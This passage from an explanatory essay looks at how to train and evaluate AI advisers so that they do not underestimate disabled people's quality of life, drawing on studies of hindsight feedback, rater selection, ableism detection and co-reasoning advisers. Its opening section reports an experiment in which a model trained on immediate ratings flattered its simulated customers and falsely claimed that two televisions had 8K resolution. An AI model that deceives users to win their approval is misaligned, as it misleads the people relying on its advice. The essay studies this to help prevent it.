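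2. The customer needs something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one product or none.
3. In ordinary training, the customer compares two such conversations immediately. In hindsight simulation, the customer first finds out whether the purchase met the need.
4. The researchers train the assistant on these comparisons.

They scored each purchase separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.75.

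Ordinary training made one small model, Llama 2 7B, very good at pleasing its simulated customers. Their satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases scored −0.71 on average. In one example, a model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight produced an average satisfaction of only 0.41, but purchases scored 0.18 on average.

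The researchers then had 200 people shop with a slightly newer model, Llama 3 8B, trained in one of the two ways.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows that people were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so relying on immediate ratings is risky.

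The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Purchases by simulated customers still averaged 0.12 when the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, although it was less accurate than the larger model. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

This removes the reward for flattery but not any bias already in the simulator. If it has learned to portray wheelchair users as usually exhausted, it will describe the woman taking the job and being worn out by March. A rater who reads that story will mark down the advice to take the job, even if the rater uses a wheelchair, because the story presents the outsiders' forecast as something that happened.

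A simulator is more reliable about whether a television is 8K than about how the woman's year went, because only the first can be checked against a list of features. The developer could instead show raters what wheelchair users reported a year after taking similar jobs. This would combine hindsight with the kind of facts a model needs anyway.

How long to wait matters too. Liang and colleagues show that after *N* periods, the part of the future that raters haven't seen can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

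γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. Suppose that a period is a month, γ is 0.9 and monthly rewards can differ by at most 1 point. The limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two. Someone who rates advice one month after a spinal injury is judging it at what may be the worst time, and that rating would repeat the outsiders' neglect of adaptation.

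Simulated hindsight, like ratings of real outcomes, can miss overcautious advice. In the experiment with people, buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable, but people who bought nothing received no new information.

### Changing the raters

In the example of pooled ratings, disabled and nondisabled raters held equally strong opposite views, so the better reply won only if disabled raters had more than half the weight. A developer can increase their weight by recruiting more of them, counting their ratings more heavily, or fixing their share in advance. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes jury learning, a 2022 method that fixes the share in advance. The method predicts how each rater would judge a text, then combines the predictions for a "jury" whose make-up the developer has chosen.

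Evidence suggests that the choice of raters changes how a model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. They then trained seven models on ratings from contrasting groups, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives. Depending on the contrast, the models' scores for toxicity or emotional awareness differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

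How raters' disagreements were handled had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's choice, and a five-point scale worked about 22% better than a choice between two options. This is encouraging when disabled raters are in the minority, because a majority vote can discard their ratings. But Ali and colleagues did not compare disabled and nondisabled raters, and a nontoxic answer can still underestimate how good someone's life is.

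*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) did use disabled raters. Over 100 disabled people took part in workshops that helped define the harms, and four raters with experience of disability judged 525 answers from three models. Some of the harms resemble the job-offer case. For instance, a Deaf user who asked about careers got a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. Among questions with no hostile intent, advice about work and money had one of the highest rates of harm, at 30.3%, though few questions covered it.

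Two raters judged each answer and disagreed on 143 of them. Agreement was especially poor on pity, with a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters also gave the highest severity scores to harms related to their own disabilities, and none of the authors had direct experience of being deaf. Recruiting "disabled raters" as a single group can therefore mean that outsiders judge the answers given to a Deaf user.

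Someone also has to settle disputed answers. The project was designed to keep outsiders from making the final decision, but Kim and colleagues gave the disputed answers to a fifth rater, an expert in testing AI systems who had no lived experience of disability. That rater judged 57 of the 143 harmful, which brought the overall rate of harmful answers to 23.6%. The rate would have been 40% if every disputed answer had counted as harmful, and about 13% if none had.

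Another approach is to model groups separately instead of pooling their ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward models for particular users and training methods that adapt to a group's preferences from very little information. This approach can help a new wheelchair user only if other wheelchair users' ratings help predict hers.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found little sign of this for other characteristics. They trained a model on 147,297 judgements of matters such as politeness and offensiveness, and gave it the raters' age, gender, race and education. These details improved its predictions for raters in the training data, but a number identifying each rater worked much better. For new raters, neither kind of information helped. The model had mostly used unusual combinations of characteristics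 to recognise individuals.

The 2026 study that describes jury learning found, more favourably, that richer combinations of social characteristics do help to explain why raters differ. Neither result settles the question for disability, which may affect judgements about wheelchair users' lives more than age affects judgements about politeness. Disabled raters can still correct beliefs that outsiders share, such as the idea that travel usually exhausts wheelchair users. But a developer should not expect to learn what the woman would prefer from a label on her profile.

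### Using a model to detect ableism

Disabled raters are few and their time is limited, so a developer may want a model to check answers automatically. In Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, disabled people, nondisabled people and several AI systems rated the same 200 social media comments. The researchers considered 175 of the comments ableist and the other 25 not. These are the average ratings for ableism, from 1 to 10:

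| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Nondisabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Gemini rated the ableist comments lower than even nondisabled people did, while Claude rated them higher than disabled people did. Claude also gave 6.6 to a post objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated that post 1.33. A filter based on Claude's ratings might have removed a disabled person's complaint about ableism.

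Most systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, especially when the comment sounded kind. Disabled people gave a toxicity rating of 9.67 to a remark that autism is a gift because it "makes you smart", while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Kindly worded remarks matter most here because advice to take the quieter post would probably sound considerate too. Ordinary safety filters do even worse. Kim and colleagues ran two of them on the answers their raters had judged harmful, and the filters flagged 1% and 2% of those answers.

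Forty other disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of their ratings. They appreciated that the models recognised common forms of ableism, but often found the explanations generic, clinical or condescending. Some also contained mistaken assumptions about the comment.

A newer study is more favourable to models. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, compared GPT-4o's comments on short stories with comments that combined the views of several disabled people. Just over 100 other disabled people agreed with the two sets about equally often. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's comments, 23.4% preferred the disabled people's, and the rest had no preference.

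Presentation probably explains much of that preference, since participants liked GPT-4o's consistency and accessible style. The researchers had used GPT-4o to draft summaries of the disabled people's comments, so the comparison was not purely between people and a machine. They had also selected stories in which pilot readers found ableism, so a model that labels everything ableist would have had fewer chances to be wrong than in the earlier study.

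All these detectors look for offensive or stereotyped language, but advice without such language can still rest on a low estimate of someone's quality of life. A model might be more useful for scoring the test that compares recommendations with and without a wheelchair, since counting changed recommendations takes much less judgement than deciding whether a sentence is ableist.

### When a question is worth more than an estimate

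An assistant can ask the woman whether monthly travel would exhaust her. Asking is worthwhile if her answer could improve the advice enough to justify the trouble of answering.

Suppose the quieter post is better for one wheelchair user in five, because travel would exhaust them, and the new job is better for the rest. Suppose also that users answer correctly nine times in ten when asked about this. An assistant that always recommends the quieter post would give the right advice to 20% of these users, while one that asks and follows their answers would give it to 90%.

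If an assistant's estimate is wrong enough, it will calculate that asking the woman can't change its advice. If it estimates that travel exhausts 60% of wheelchair users, a "no" from her lowers its estimate for her to 14%, and it changes its advice. If it starts at 95%, a "no" lowers the estimate only to 68%, and it still recommends the quieter post. A developer therefore can't let the model decide when to ask. It would be safer to require the assistant to ask before giving any advice that relies on a disability, provided that it then gives the answer proper weight.

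Asking users questions is less useful when they cannot know the answer, as when the newly injured man tries to predict how he will feel in a year. It also adds little when a wrong guess would do no harm, as with a choice of film, or when users have already explained.

### Reasoning with the user

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Lang (2025) proposes a personalised AI adviser that reasons with its user over time. The adviser keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. In this "co-reasoning" relationship, the adviser has more authority than a flatterer but does not substitute its judgement for the user's.

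When a user rejects what the adviser believes about them, the adviser may have been wrong all along, the user's values may have changed, or the user may be making excuses for not living up to them. If the adviser always accepts the user's latest statement, it will indulge excuses, but if it never does, it will hold people to values they have outgrown. Lang proposes that each side give reasons. When a change is large, sudden and hard to understand, the adviser can ask for a fuller explanation and decline to update its beliefs about the user without one, but it may not veto the user's choice.

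With the job offer, the adviser might point out that the woman has twice refused jobs with travel and ask what is different now. She might answer that those jobs meant flying, an airline had once broken her wheelchair, and this employer is a train ride away. Lang thinks advisers need such testimony even if they have plenty of other data, because they do not see the user's life.

The demand for reasons could also reproduce the mistake. An adviser with an outsider's beliefs would find a wheelchair user's high rating surprising, so it may ask her to justify being happy when it wouldn't ask anyone else. Becoming disabled can also change a person's values abruptly. Lang allows that a transformative experience can be a reason to accept a radical change, but the adviser still has to recognise that the person has had such an experience.

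Lang recognises that the adviser may influence the values it is meant to learn. People tend to trust machines too much, and someone who hears often enough that they are tired may come to believe it. Isolated users are at greater risk. Lang suggests that advisers should by default influence people as little as possible, for instance by stating facts in neutral terms. The proposal is a philosophical design, and no one has yet tested whether such conversations lead to better decisions.

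### What questions cost

Some disabled people need much longer than others to answer an assistant's questions. Someone who writes ten words a minute with an eye-controlled computer needs four minutes for a 40-word reply. Kim and colleagues count "digital strain" as a harm, because very long or inconsistently formatted answers can overload people who process text differently. Lang leaves to future work the design of advisers for people who cannot manage long discussions. Many surveys also leave out some of these people, so an assistant that cannot ask them much has fewer reports to rely on.

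Remembering the answers would spare users from explaining themselves again in every conversation. But the assistant would hold a lasting record of users' disabilities, which it could apply to unrelated questions without telling them. Users would need to be able to see and delete the record.

Questions can also pressure people to disclose a disability they would rather keep private. Disclosure may also make the advice worse. Disabled people in the workshops for *DisaBench* reported that answers got worse once they mentioned a disability, and Kim and colleagues made this one of their categories of harm. A user who has had that experience has good reason not to mention a disability, but will then get advice that ignores barriers such as stairs and broken lifts.

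An assistant can reduce this pressure by asking what people need for a task instead of asking about their diagnosis. Before helping anyone decide on a job that involves travel, it could ask whether they need anything specific from trains, hotels or working hours, and say that they can skip the question. The woman could reply "step-free hotels" without mentioning her wheelchair, and a colleague who has to be home by six for a child could answer the same question.
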